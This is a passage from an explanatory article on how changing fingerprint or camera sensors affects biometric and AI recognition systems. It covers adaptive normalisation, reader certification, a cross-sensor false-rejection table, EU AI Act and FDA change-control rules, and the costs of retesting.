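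Adapting a network during use requires no labelled data from the new sensor. Many networks subtract each feature's average and divide by its spread, both calculated from the training data. An adaptive network recalculates them from the images it is currently receiving. If the new sensor lowers all contrast values by 2, the average also falls by 2, so subtracting it removes the change.

This adaptation works only if the new images show the same mixture of cases as the training data. The hypothetical detector was trained on equal numbers of live and fake fingers, with an average contrast of zero. At a real door, almost every finger is live. The average on reader B would then be −1 rather than −2, so the contrast rule would add only 1 to each value. The detector would accept 50% of live fingers, compared with 15.9% without adaptation and 84.1% originally. On reader A, where nothing needed correcting,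 the same rule would lower acceptance of live fingers from 84.1% to 50%.

One measure is to adapt the camera instead of the model. Lens, a 2025 method that chooses among several photographs of a scene, gained about 26 points on two benchmarks but had no advantage on one of them after Yuan and colleagues rebuilt it.

If the owner knows which device is new and has data from it, partial retraining may be the safest choice. De Fauw and colleagues retrained only the stage that turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissue, although they first had to collect new hand-drawn outlines.

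### Certified readers

A buyer can try to prevent differences between sensors instead of correcting for them. Appendix F of the FBI's *Electronic Biometric Transmission Specification* sets limits for fingerprint readers on scale, geometric distortion, sharpness, noise and the range of grey levels. For a reader with 500 pixels per inch, for instance, the scale must be accurate to within 1%, and at least 80% of prints must span 200 or more grey levels. Manufacturers submit sample prints and measurements from test targets.

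These limits exclude the large differences in resolution that caused many of the errors in the study of nine sensors, but they still allow some variation. On a print 20 mm long, a 1% error is about four pixels, so two certified readers with opposite errors could differ by about eight pixels, slightly less than the usual distance between two ridges.

Certification concerns the images a reader produces and does not test how well a matcher works with them. All four West Virginia readers were certified, but error rates generally still rose when the two prints came from different readers. Lugini measured several differences between their images. The two Cross Match readers produced darker ridges than the others, and the number of minutiae varied by device. Two programs for measuring quality disagreed on the best reader, with one rating the Guardian highest and the other the Seek. The digID calibrates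 itself to make every print comply with the FBI's standard, yet it had the most errors of the four.

Emanuela Marasco told CVPR Daily that she had tried to understand how images vary between devices, but that there was no model for this. Her group therefore turned to neural networks that learn a description of the fingerprint meant to stay the same across sensors.

Police normally take all ten fingers, while the West Virginia study used one. This may explain why police booking sites chose freely among certified scanners with no known change in error rates, despite these findings. In the NIST tests of contactless devices, using more fingers made up for much of the loss from a poorer device, so small differences between certified scanners may hardly matter to the police, but an office door that reads a single finger cannot compensate in this way.

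### What standards and laws ask for after a change

The ISO/IEC standard on interoperability testing (2008) requires testers to measure performance across products and compare it with each product's performance by itself. For fingerprint readers, this means testing every combination of the reader used for enrolment and the reader used later. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a tester who claims to follow it must meet its requirements.

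A 2009 poster from Purdue University, *Improving Fingerprint Sensor Interoperability*, shows what such a comparison can reveal. It gives false rejection rates for eight sensors, four of which appear here, in per cent:

| Enrolled on | Tested on S1 | Tested on S3 | Tested on S4 | Tested on S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.47 | 5.60 | 4.44 | 31.03 |
| S3 | 8.57 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 2.73 |
| S4 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.60 |
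| S6 | 33.86 | 2.99 | 1.30 | 0.17 |

Each of the four sensors rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users when it took both prints. Combining S4 and S6 also worked fairly well, but combining S1 and S6 failed about a third of the time. The average over the twelve mixed combinations is 8.3%, which would mislead a buyer about nearly all of them. The project was working on a mathematical correction for the images but had not yet reported results with corrected images.

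The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for data, accuracy and robustness that apply only to high-risk systems. If such a system learns from data, Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data also have to reflect the setting where the system will operate, as far as that purpose requires. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

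Neither article mentions a change of sensor or sets a maximum error rate. A provider could reasonably read "setting" to include the cameras at the site, and a test on those cameras would be good evidence of compliance, but the text does not expressly require one. Under other provisions, an unplanned change that affects compliance counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. Customers who make such a change can become subject to the provider's duties. However, someone has to test a new camera before anyone knows whether it affects compliance.

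The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act's category of remote biometric identification excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity, so the duties would usually not apply to an ordinary fingerprint door lock.

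Under a 2022 amendment to US federal law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it submits a medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan.

The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software recommends describing each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. It gives new sources of the same type of signal as an example of a suitable change, which seems to include a scanner from another manufacturer. The plan should state in advance the performance the software must reach with the new source, and the manufacturer should not release the change if the software falls short. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach.

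Such a plan forces the manufacturer to decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results. It does not make the outcome on the new scanner more predictable, and it can't cover a scanner whose images need a different kind of correction from the one in the plan.

### What the measures cost

Using only one model of sensor avoids most of the testing, but it ties the buyer to one supplier, who can raise the price or stop making the device. Even then, the sensor still changes as parts wear out and the manufacturer updates the built-in software. A list of certified sensors preserves some competition, but the sensors on it still differ from one another.

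Retesting keeps the choice of supplier open, but the work grows with the number of devices. A company with five readers that adds a sixth has eleven new combinations to test: one with the new reader alone and ten that pair it with an old reader, counting both directions. Detecting a doubling of a 1% FNMR takes about 850 people. If each spent five minutes at the new reader, the captures alone would take about 70 hours. The company can reduce the work by using its own staff and their existing references, and by testing only the directions that will occur.

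Corrections can require much less data. Ross and Nadgir marked only eight pairs of images, and Grosz and colleagues restored most of their spoof detectors' performance with 200 images from the new reader. But the owner still needs a trial to find out whether the correction worked, and using less data for the correction does not make that trial smaller.

A company can also add sensors, for example by taking a face image as well as a fingerprint. Poh and colleagues found that using every available sensor increased accuracy, but also the time per person and the cost of equipment and maintenance. They suggest asking for a further sample only when the earlier ones are inconclusive. This saves time for most people, but if a new reader produces many inconclusive scores, many more people will have to give a second sample, and the queue will grow even if the final error rate doesn't rise.
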